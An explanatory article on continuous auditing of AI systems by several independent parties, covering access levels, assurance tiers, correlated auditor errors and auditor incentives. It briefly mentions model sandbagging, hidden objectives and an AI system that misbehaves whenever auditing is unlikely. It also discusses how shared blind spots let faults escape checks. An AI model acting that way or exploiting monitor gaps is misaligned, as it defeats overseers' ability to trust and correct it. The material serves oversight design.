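# Continuous auditing of AI data, models and decisions by many independent parties

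## What continuous multi-party auditing is

In continuous multi-party auditing, several auditors, independent of the developer and of one another, keep checking an AI system throughout its training and use. The more common practice is a single round of checks shortly before release. Continuous multi-party auditing combines continuous auditing, which accountants developed for large computer systems in the 1980s, with third-party auditing, which is familiar from company accounts.

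*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as "a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence" about an organisation's actions or properties, and of reporting the result to the people it concerns. The auditor compares that evidence with a stated standard, which may be a law, a technical norm or the developer's own claims. The choice of standard can decide the result. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, produced false alarms at a higher rate for Black defendants. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk of reoffending in each racial group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) shows that both claims hold, each under its own definition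 of fairness. Whether something is a fault, meaning anything an audit ought to find, therefore depends on the standard, and auditors who have not agreed on a standard can disagree without either having made a mistake.

### Who audits whom

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies the three conventional types of audit to AI. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products, as many corporate AI ethics teams do. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks whether the supplier has kept to the contract. For example, a public body buying facial recognition software might require a check for bias. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does the checking, usually against standards set beforehand, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when it examines medical AI tools before they go on sale.

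It is not always clear who counts as an auditor. Some people would call a consultant a third-party auditor even if the developer picks and pays them, but the payment makes it doubtful that the work is external oversight. Journalists and academics have exposed many of the best-known failures of AI systems, but they are not conventionally considered auditors. A broader definition includes anyone who checks a developer's data, models or decisions against a stated standard and reports the result. The developer or operator being examined is called the auditee.

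An auditor can also be an AI system. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes audit departments that use AI agents to test every transaction instead of a sample. This makes constant checking practical, but it makes the auditor's independence harder to establish. An agent controlled by a separate organisation may still run on the auditee's servers, or on the same underlying model as the system it checks. The paper therefore grades independence on three scales: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor and auditee share, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

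### What continuity and plurality are for

An AI system can change after an audit even if the model stays the same, because the developer may alter its instructions, its input and output filters, or the tools it can call. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this configuration drift and warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a system's surroundings change too, as data shifts, users adapt to its outputs, and people put it to unplanned uses. They also note that companies have engineered products to do well on a known test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

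Continuous auditing can check some things less often than others, and Brundage and colleagues propose setting the interval by how quickly each thing changes. Auditors would review governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year. A major training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the behaviour of the interface customers use to query the model. Each certificate would list the conditions it rests on, including the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or go back for review if any of them changed materially. There is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

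Using several auditors is meant to address a different weakness, which is that a single auditor may err or may come to serve the auditee's interests (capture). For years, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested facial recognition products without measuring whether error rates differed between demographic groups. It began measuring this only after an outside audit, Gender Shades, had raised the question, and found that the products misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Raji and colleagues present this as an example of limited capacity, but it also shows how plurality differs from continuity. The institute was already repeating its test, and repeating it further would have left the same gap. A second party helped by asking a different question.

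As examples of capture, Raji and colleagues recount that Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and that Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Hired outsiders are also vulnerable to capture when the client controls publication. A company that faces several auditors has to win over or silence all of them, which should be harder. The benefit is smaller if the auditors make correlated errors and tend to miss the same faults.

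### Data, models and decisions

Auditors of training data check where the data came from, whom they represent, and how they were labelled and processed. Faults include skewed samples, wrong labels, unlawfully collected material and examples that an attacker has planted to make the model misbehave. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that developers often regard documenting their data as optional and time-consuming, which leaves auditors without details of irregular processing or poor labelling. A model can perform well even when its data are faulty. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised 100% accuracy across all demographic groups while it faced legal action in several jurisdictions over how it had obtained its images of faces.

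The trained model gets most of the attention. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. A model auditor tests for dangerous capabilities, such as writing working attack code, and attacks the safeguards as a hostile user would (red-teaming). Faults include a capability that the developer did not report, a safeguard that fails, and a hidden objective, which is a goal instilled by training that ordinary tests do not reveal. The auditor also has to allow for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and confirm that the tested model is the one customers get.

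Auditors check the decisions of AI systems in use by examining records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists the main ones: logs of the model's answers, the prompts in force, the document stores it draws on, and traces of the actions and tool calls of AI agents. Auditors look for wrong or discriminatory decisions, performance that has decayed since release, and actions that nobody authorised. Wrong decisions can be hard to identify because the correct answer may arrive late or never. A lender, for example, does not learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Auditors also cannot infer how a whole system will behave from the soundness of its parts, since a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside an agent that chains many tool calls.

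Few audits look beyond the model to the system around it. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that did. About two thirds of those proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

Mökander and colleagues instead separate audits of the model from audits of the applications built on it, and add audits of the company's governance. Governance audits are useful because a company's release decisions and internal rules help an auditor judge how far to trust everything else the company provides.

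### Black-box and white-box access

How much of this an auditor can do depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and sees the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input). Grey-box access lies in between and may include the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

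Usage of the term "white-box access" varies, most importantly on whether it covers training data. Brundage and colleagues include the data, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically excludes them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses a separate term, outside-the-box access, for data, code, documentation and internal test results. Readers therefore can't tell from the term alone whether an auditor with white-box access saw the training data.

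Sampling a model's outputs reveals only what the auditor's inputs happen to draw out. With deeper access, including the weights, an auditor can mount stronger attacks, retrain the model to expose abilities that its safeguards conceal, and examine what happens inside it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that auditors are also limited by how much time and information about the model they get. They give the example of two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Companies have reasons to limit access, since deeper access raises the risk that someone steals the weights or leaks trade secrets, and supervising visitors takes staff time. One response is the embedded evaluator, an outside auditor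 who works inside the company with access close to an employee's.

Black-box access is useful in an arrangement with many auditors because it makes tests easy to repeat, works on any model, and shows how the system actually responds to queries. In the typical division of labour that Vadlamani and colleagues describe, internal teams have white-box access, contracted third parties have grey-box access, and outside researchers and users have only black-box access. But the outsiders see behaviour in everyday use that may never appear in a controlled test. Since no single party sees everything, there is a reason to have several auditors even apart from the risks of error and capture.

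### From accounting to AI

Continuous auditing began as a first-party tool. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991) described the Continuous Process Auditing System (CPAS), which AT&T Bell Laboratories built for the company's internal auditors. *CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) described a version that copied routine management reports from a large billing system to a separate workstation, extracted key figures and tested them against rules that auditors supplied. One rule was that dollars billed should equal the invoices received, minus those that failed checks, adjusted for any change in the invoices held back. A deviation beyond a set threshold raised an alarm. Minor alarms went to operating managers, more serious ones called in an auditor, and the most serious also went to top management.

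Tests that auditors would normally run once a year ran every day, and the auditor stepped in only for exceptions. But auditors had to understand the system more deeply at the start, and few organisations had the data to set sensible alarm thresholds. Bell Labs tried the prototype on two very large financial systems, but the company never put it into operation after four years of testing, according to *The Never Ending Audit* (2002), an article in CFO magazine.

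Proposals for third-party auditing of AI arose instead from distrust of companies' ethics principles. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that outsiders needed a way to verify developers' claims, and that auditors with privileged access could do so without making secrets public. It described four possible forms: an independent body with government-backed powers to impose sanctions, audits done entirely within government by more than one agency, a private expert organisation or a group of them, and internal audits that are partly published. It could recommend only a task force to study these options, because there were no established techniques for auditing AI at the time.

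Two years later, Raji and colleagues objected that legislators were writing rules mainly for audits that companies would run on themselves. They surveyed auditing in finance, health, transport and other fields and concluded that whether an audit works depends on its institutional design, which covers who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, and what has to happen afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, combined the two lines of work. It proposes that third parties audit companies whose systems are within about a year of the state of the art, and that they continue to do so throughout development and use.

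### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much a sceptical outsider can rely on an audit's conclusions. The cost figures are their rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Who audits | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, with some added outputs and settings | One organisation or small team | $300,000–600,000 |
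| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box | Accredited organisation, often with subcontractors | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, with training data | Several accredited auditors | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full, with checks on hardware | Several teams with no shared dependencies | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor examines one system and accepts most of what the company says without checking it. Such an audit can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal and obvious gaps between policy and documentation, but it cannot detect deliberate concealment. Its conclusions also go out of date quickly.

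An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence they gather directly. They rerun a sample of the company's internal tests, interview staff across departments, look for sandbagging and verify that the audited model matches the deployed one. These checks expose negligence and cherry-picked results. The auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so they would miss an undisclosed training run.

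Auditing becomes both continuous and multi-party at AAL-3. Auditors stay for years, may examine any process or decision, review major decisions as the company makes them, and monitor its computing use for undeclared training runs. Their funding must come from someone other than the company. Most concealment should come to light if the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. Using several auditors guards well against capture, because one honest auditor can expose what the others hide, but it helps less when no auditor knows what to look for. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best current alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at this level, and even an honest, competent auditor can miss these.

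AAL-4 is for cases where the auditee may take every opportunity to cheat, such as a treaty between rival states. Independently selected teams would check one another's work, inspect sites without notice, and rely on tamper-evident logs and on hardware that produces cryptographic evidence of what it has run. They would also attack the verification system to find its weaknesses. The auditee should then be able to cheat undetected only by using wholly new methods of evasion or undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography.

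In January 2026, the authors considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 feasible by mid-2026. They considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, in both cases only with heavy investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Using several auditors becomes standard only above AAL-2.

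The levels reflect expert judgement about what auditors with a given kind of access should be able to find. Whether the more expensive levels are worth their cost depends on two empirical questions: whether an added auditor finds faults that the others missed, and whether auditors keep looking month after month when most checks find nothing and few people could tell if they stopped.

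## Theory: when several auditors miss the same fault

An additional auditor helps only by finding faults that the others miss. How many it finds depends on how much its errors overlap with theirs, and this overlap can matter more than the number of auditors.

Suppose five auditors each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, meaning that one auditor's miss makes another's no more likely, the share of faults that all five miss is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, which is about one in 3,000. Suppose instead that none of the auditors can see 10% of faults, perhaps because all five rely on a log that omits those faults, and that each auditor independently misses 11.1% of the rest. Each auditor still misses 20% overall, so testing them one at a time would reveal no difference. But the share of faults that all five miss is now about 10%, some 300 times as high.

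In this blind-spot case, the second auditor provides most of the benefit of having a group. Two auditors together miss 11.1% of faults and three miss 10.1%. Adding a fourth and a fifth lowers the miss rate by about a tenth of a percentage point in total.

### The overlap between two auditors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two AI models accept the same false claim. It applies equally to two auditors with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

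joint miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two auditors with miss rates p₁ and p₂ both miss a fault with probability p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)). The first term is the joint miss rate under independence. ρ is the correlation between the two auditors' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for auditors who miss exactly the same faults. In the blind-spot case, each auditor misses 20% of faults and they jointly miss 11.1%, compared with 4% under independence. The square root is 0.16, so ρ is (0.111 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.44.

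The joint miss rate cannot exceed min(p₁, p₂), the miss rate of the better auditor. It equals that rate when the other auditor misses everything the better one misses. For miss rates of 10% and 5%, Gorbett and colleagues put the joint rate at 0.5% if the auditors' errors are independent and at 5% in the worst case. They also calculate the share of the better auditor's misses that the other one catches. In the five-auditor example, a second auditor would catch 80% of the first one's misses if their errors were independent, but catches only 44% in the blind-spot case.

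Lower correlation does not guarantee a lower joint miss rate, because an auditor who works differently may also miss more faults. Adding such an auditor can still help. Two similar auditors who each miss 20% of faults jointly miss 11.1%. If an independent auditor who misses half of all faults replaces one of them, the pair jointly misses 10%. The difference is larger when a sixth auditor joins the five. Another of the same kind barely changes the group's joint miss rate of 10%, but one who misses 60% of both the invisible faults and the rest cuts it to 6%.

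### The effective number of auditors

A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for survey samples turns the correlation into an effective number of auditors, the number of fully independent auditors who would carry as much information as the actual group:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 5 and ρ = 0.44, the five auditors count as about 1.8 independent auditors. The effective number stays below 1/ρ, here 2.25, however many more auditors join at the same correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to the errors of AI models used as judges and finds that nine of them count as two.

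The formula follows from how averaging a group's judgments affects their errors. Independent errors tend to cancel out, but an error that everyone shares remains. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. They check bias only as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, yet averaging cuts their random noise to 0.29 of a single evaluator's. Their combined verdicts are much steadier but hardly less biased, which could make the group look more trustworthy than it is.

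A group's effective number depends on what it is used for. Here it is 1.8 for averaging, but 1.4 when it means the number of independent auditors who would leave 10% of faults unfound. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, likewise found that the effective size of a panel of AI judges depended on which property the researchers matched.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, for groups of three or more, correlations between pairs do not determine how often the whole group fails at once. In a variant of the example, no fault is invisible, but 36% of faults are hard, and each auditor independently misses 55.6% of the hard ones and none of the others. Each auditor still has a 20% miss rate, each pair still correlates at 0.44, and the formula still gives 1.8. But all five miss only 1.9% of faults, compared with 10% in the original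 example. With ten auditors, this would fall to 0.1%, while ten auditors with a shared blind spot would still miss 10%.

Whether faults are hard or invisible therefore matters a great deal, and pairwise statistics cannot settle it. That requires counting how often all the auditors miss the same known fault. Chen shows that this all-miss rate also caps what aggregation can achieve, since no way of choosing among answers helps when all of them are wrong.

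### Why auditors who never communicate make the same mistakes

The theory of correlated errors owes much to software engineering. To protect a critical system such as an aircraft's flight controls, engineers can have separate teams write versions of the same program, then choose the output by majority vote. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why engineers were wrong to hope that separately written versions would fail independently.

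Their model gives each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. For any one input, two versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the probability that both versions fail would be the squared mean. The true probability is at least that high because a variance cannot be negative, and the two are equal only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee compare this with tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, not 25%, because when one lands tails, the 60% condition is more likely, and so is tails on the other coin.

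For auditors, θ(x) is the probability of missing fault x. It is 1 for the invisible faults in the example and 0.111 for the rest. Its variance, 0.071, equals the gap between the actual joint miss rate of 11.1% and the 4% expected under independence. This gap arises when auditors find the same faults difficult, even if they have never spoken to one another or copied anything.

Auditors with a low average miss rate can still miss the same faults, and assuming independence can then underestimate their joint misses by a larger factor. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example in which a randomly chosen software version fails on 0.58% of demands. If versions failed independently, two would fail together on 0.00336% of demands, but the actual rate is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, designers who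 assumed independence would expect to need five versions to bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion, when they would actually need seventeen.

In practice, difficulty varies partly because of what people share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared working conditions as common causes of error among voters who do not influence one another. For auditors, the equivalents would include documents supplied by the auditee, a standard set of tests, and similar professional training. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which two ways of checking a satellite catalogue imported the same table of constants. The two checks could not disagree about a satellite's status code on any input, so neither could catch an error in the table.

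Auditors can also miss faults because they resemble the auditee. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the difficulty model to AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it. A flaw escapes if the builder makes it and the checker misses it, and a checker similar to the builder tends to be weakest where the builder errs most. The same checker may therefore be independent of one builder but not of another. People can lose independence too, for instance by reading an AI system's verdict before forming their own.

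### What different methods can change

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to versions drawn from a single pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

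probability that both fail = (mean of θ_A)(mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and vice versa, the covariance of their failures is negative, and the two methods fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

Suppose that three of the five auditors use method A and two use method B. Each method has a blind spot covering 10% of faults, the blind spots do not overlap, and each auditor independently misses 11.1% of the faults outside their own. Every auditor again misses 20%. But only 3.2% of faults escape both an auditor using A and one using B, less than the 4% under independence, and 0.14% escape all five, instead of 10%. With four auditors on method A and one on B, 1.1% would escape all five. This agrees with Littlewood and Miller's result that, other things being equal, a group should spread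 its members as evenly as possible over the available methods if one success is enough.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system, and consider a positive one likely. Even then, different methods would outperform a single method of the same average reliability. Overlap between failures also matters for layers of AI safety measures, because extra layers add no protection if they all fail under the same conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this overlap by comparing seven alignment techniques against seven ways they might fail.

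### Majorities and the Condorcet jury theorem

The usual argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when voters choose independently between a right and a wrong answer, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. As an odd-numbered group of such voters grows, its majority becomes more likely to be right, with a probability that approaches 1. Five independent auditors who each recognise 80% of faults would recognise 94.2% by majority vote.

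When votes are not independent, adding voters need not make the majority certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes can often be treated as independent within each set of circumstances the voters share, but some of those circumstances will mislead nearly everyone. A very large group is then right only when the circumstances favour the truth, and half the time when they favour neither answer. A majority of auditors with the 10% blind spot could never recognise more than 90% of faults.

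Majority voting can even miss more faults than a single auditor would. In the hard-fault case, each auditor is more likely to miss a hard fault than to find it, so a larger group voting by majority is more likely to miss it too. Five auditors voting by majority miss 21.7% of all faults, compared with 20% for one auditor, and the figure rises towards 36% as the group grows. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in software and constructed a case in which seven versions did better than any other number.

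The blind-spot and hard-fault cases have the same pairwise correlation. They therefore also illustrate a point that *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) takes from the literature on correlated votes, which is that majority accuracy can differ greatly even when the correlations between pairs are the same.

### How many flags should trigger action

A group of auditors needs a rule for when to act on its members' flags. The table compares three rules for a group of five, assuming that each auditor misses 20% of faults and independently raises a false alarm on 5% of sound cases.

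| Flags needed | False alarms | Misses: independent errors | Misses: 10% of faults invisible | Misses: 36% of faults hard | Misses: two methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22.6% | 0.032% | 10.0% | 1.9% | 0.14% |
| Two | 2.3% | 0.67% | 10.1% | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| Three (majority) | 0.12% | 5.8% | 11.0% | 21.7% | 13.9% |

Acting on any single flag catches the most faults in every case, but raises a false alarm on 22.6% of sound ones. If 100 of 10,000 cases contained a fault, people would have to deal with some 2,240 false alarms to find at most 100 faults. Requiring two flags would cut the false alarms to about 220. (If the auditors' false alarms overlap, the any-flag rule produces fewer of them.)

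A majority rule nearly eliminates false alarms by discarding every lone warning, including the correct ones. This is particularly damaging when auditors use different methods. The three auditors using method A can outvote the two using method B on faults that only B reveals, so the mixed group misses 13.9% of faults under majority rule, compared with 11.0% for a group using one method. Littlewood and colleagues similarly point out that diversity can make a software system less reliable when two of its three versions must be right.

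The best rule depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. In the nuclear plant protection system that Littlewood and colleagues describe, either of two channels can shut the reactor down on its own. An unnecessary shutdown is expensive, but a missed emergency could be far worse. AI auditors could use different thresholds for different responses, so that one flag is enough to prompt a closer look, while a disruptive step such as withdrawing a model needs stronger evidence.

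### What a unanimous all-clear is worth

A unanimous all-clear does not show whether the auditors are all right or all wrong. Suppose one system in ten contains a fault and none of the five auditors flags anything. If their errors are independent, the chance that the system is faulty falls to about one in 22,000. If 10% of faults lie in a blind spot that all five share, the chance is about one in 70.

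Further all-clears can become less reassuring if an invisible fault also prevents false alarms, as it might by corrupting a log that everyone uses. The chance of a hidden fault after a unanimous all-clear is then lowest with three auditors, at 1.3%, and rises to 3% with twenty. Twenty auditors would usually raise at least one false alarm about a sound system, so if none of them does, that is some evidence that something is suppressing the flags. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found this effect in models of legal evidence, archaeological evidence and cryptographic tests, where even a small chance of systematic failure made high confidence very hard to reach.

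Too little disagreement may therefore be a warning sign. The five auditors would disagree on 67% of faults if their errors were independent, but on only 40% in the blind-spot case. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, call such a shortfall a dissent deficit. They count it as evidence of dependence only after allowing for easy questions and differences in skill, which also reduce disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that, in general, AI judges' scores and disagreements alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Detecting such an error requires further assumptions or an outside reference, such as cases with known answers.

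Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way round this. They give two checkers a claim and its opposite separately. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. In their illustration, both checkers accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs and also accept the true one in 6 of those 10, so they share at least 6 errors. In the other 4 pairs, they accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same as correct agreement. The method therefore gives only a minimum for shared error, and that minimum is low for checkers that rarely contradict themselves.

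### What more frequent audits add

Frequent audits shorten the life of faults that auditors can see. If faults arise at random moments and each audit finds every visible one, a visible fault lasts on average half the interval between audits. Moving from yearly to weekly audits therefore cuts its mean life from 26 weeks to half a week. More frequent audits don't shorten the life of a fault in a blind spot that all the auditors share, because every audit misses it.

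Suppose that 20 new faults arise each year, two of them invisible to the auditors. Yearly audits leave an average of nine visible faults in the system at any time, and weekly audits leave fewer than 0.2. Invisible faults accumulate at two a year on either schedule, reaching ten after five years. Weekly audits prevent much more harm from visible faults than yearly audits do, but nearly all the faults they leave in the system are invisible.

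Repeating an audit also gives the auditor another chance to catch a visible fault that they missed by chance. Arbuzov distinguishes noise, which varies from one judgment to the next, from bias, which stays with the evaluator. A second look can correct an error caused by noise, such as a lapse of attention, but an auditor who misunderstands a standard will probably misapply it again. If an automated test always gives the same output for the same input, rerunning it on an unchanged system reveals nothing new.

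More frequent audits also produce more false alarms. If false alarms are independent from one audit to the next, five auditors checking a faultless system every week under the any-flag rule would raise about 12 false alarms a year. The same auditors checking once a year would raise about one every four years. Requiring two flags would reduce the weekly auditors' false alarms to about one a year.

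Auditors may also become more alike over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. Likewise, if auditors adopt one another's successful tests, each could miss fewer faults, but the faults they still miss could overlap more.

An occasional audit by a different method can find faults that repeated audits by the same method miss. If weekly audits use method A and a yearly audit uses method B, which reveals what A misses, a fault invisible to A lasts 26 weeks on average instead of indefinitely.

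## Theory: why an auditor would keep looking

An auditor can have a low miss rate only if they actually look for faults. This takes time and money, and whether it is worthwhile for the auditor depends on who hires them, what the other auditors do, and how often there are faults to find.

### When the auditee chooses and pays the auditor

Suppose that an auditor finds a serious fault at the company that hired them. If they report it, the company may hire someone else next time, and the auditor loses future profits V. If they conceal it, the fault comes out anyway with probability q, and they then face a penalty L in fines, damages and lost business. For an auditor who cares only about money, concealment pays if

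V > q × L

If the client would bring in $250,000 a year for another four years, V is $1 million. With a penalty of $5 million, concealment pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%.

A second auditor can raise the chance that a concealed fault comes out. If the fault would come out 10% of the time with only the first auditor, and the second finds and reports it with probability r, the chance of exposure becomes 0.1 + 0.9r, which passes 20% once r exceeds about 11%. But r is specific to this fault. A second auditor who catches 80% of all faults has no chance of finding one in training data that only the first auditor is allowed to see, so the first can conceal it as safely as before.

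The second auditor may also have the same reason to keep quiet. Suppose both depend on the client and both find the fault. An auditor who expects the other to report it should report it too, since it will come out anyway. One who expects the other to stay silent again faces a 10% chance of exposure, and does better by staying silent too. Two auditors with no ties to each other can therefore both conceal a fault without discussing it.

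Brundage and colleagues warn that competition for auditees' contracts could reduce auditing to "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, and that auditors may favour a client without realising it. Even auditors who charge nothing must stay on good terms with a company to get access to its next model. Outside investigators may also need a company's help with running costs. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the non-profit evaluator METR used $400,000 worth of AI tokens to investigate a hack of the platform Hugging Face, and that OpenAI paid for them.

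An auditor who wants to avoid choosing between reporting a problem and concealing it can search less thoroughly. This saves money and leaves no evidence of a cover-up.

### Leaving it to the others

Auditors who have no conflict of interest may still leave the work to one another. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analysed a game in which one person's sacrifice benefits a whole group. In an auditing version of the game, each of N auditors gains b if at least one of them looks, and each auditor who looks loses c, which is less than b.

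An auditor who looks gets b − c. One who doesn't look gets b, unless all the others fail to look as well. If each of the others skips the check with probability p, not looking is worth b(1 − p^(N−1)) on average. When all the auditors behave alike, the equilibrium is the point at which both options are worth the same, so p^(N−1) = c/b. All N auditors skip the check with probability p^N, which gives

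chance that nobody looks = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

The table shows the result when looking costs a fifth of the benefit.

| Auditors | Chance that each one looks | Average number who look | Chance that nobody looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.7 | 13% |
| 20 | 8% | 1.6 | 18% |

A lone auditor always looks, because nobody else will. In a group of two or more, each added auditor makes the others so much less likely to look that the average number who look barely changes, while the chance that nobody looks rises towards 20%.

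The most important assumptions are that the auditors share the benefit equally and that none of them earns anything for their own findings. The model also assumes that they decide at the same time, without knowing what the others will do, and that one look is enough to catch any fault. Dropping the last assumption doesn't necessarily give a second auditor a reason to look. If a look catches only 80% of faults, a second, independent look raises the chance of catching a given fault by 16 percentage points, which is worth 0.16b, less than its cost of 0.2b.

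The game also has equilibria in which one auditor always looks and the rest never do. Auditors could reach something similar by dividing the system between them, with one auditor responsible for each part. But then no other auditor would be checking that part to catch the first one's mistakes.

Real groups may do better than the model predicts. *Procedurally Rational Volunteers* argues that there is little empirical support for the prediction that larger groups are less likely to produce a volunteer. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, suggest a reason. They gave $10 to everyone in a group except one member, and asked for a volunteer to give up a small sum so that this person would get some money too. Only one volunteer had to pay. Between 15% and 36% of participants wanted to be the one who helped, even if somebody else would have done it. If 15% of auditors were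 like this, the chance of a group having none of them would be 44% with five auditors and 4% with twenty.

When helping cost $1, a promise to name whoever paid raised the share of participants who did so from 22% to 36%. This suggests that crediting auditors by name for their findings could make them more eager to look. But when helping cost $4, only 15% paid without recognition and 19% with it, and an audit costs far more than $4.

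### When there is almost nothing to find

Paying each auditor for their own findings would reduce free-riding, but it works badly when faults are rare. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this problem the verifier's dilemma. They were studying cryptocurrencies, in which computers called miners compete to add transactions to a shared ledger and are supposed to check one another's work. Checking uses computing power that a miner could use to compete, so a miner may do better by accepting others' work unchecked. According to Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, miners did this in July 2015 and temporarily derailed the whole Bitcoin network.

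*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) describes the dilemma. If checking deters all cheating, an auditor does best to report a pass without checking. But once nobody checks, auditees can again gain by cheating. The paper proves that there is no stable arrangement in which the auditee is always honest and the auditors always check, provided that checking takes resources, honest work always passes, and auditors can report only a pass or a fail.

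A fixed reward per finding no longer covers the cost of checking once faults become rare enough. Suppose a check costs 10 and catches 80% of faults. If 5% of cases contain a fault, a reward of 250 per finding just covers the cost on average. If only 0.1% do, the reward has to be 12,500.

Punishing auditees more severely doesn't solve this. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a game between an AI system that may misbehave and an auditor that may check it. In equilibrium,

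chance of an audit = gain from misbehaving / penalty for being caught

chance of good behaviour = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

If the system gains 2 by misbehaving and loses 10 if caught, including the reward it forfeits, the auditor checks 20% of the time. Doubling the penalty cuts this to 10%, but the system misbehaves just as often as before, because the second formula depends on the auditor's reward and costs, not on the penalty. With a reward of 10 for a catch, an audit cost of 1 and a false-alarm cost of 2, the system misbehaves 25% of the time. Raising the auditor's reward to 100 brings this down to about 3%.

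Agarwal and colleagues add that this equilibrium is generally unstable, so AI systems trained on fixed rewards may never settle there. They therefore adjust the rewards during training. In their experiments with a small language model, this cut false answers on programming tests by up to 52%.

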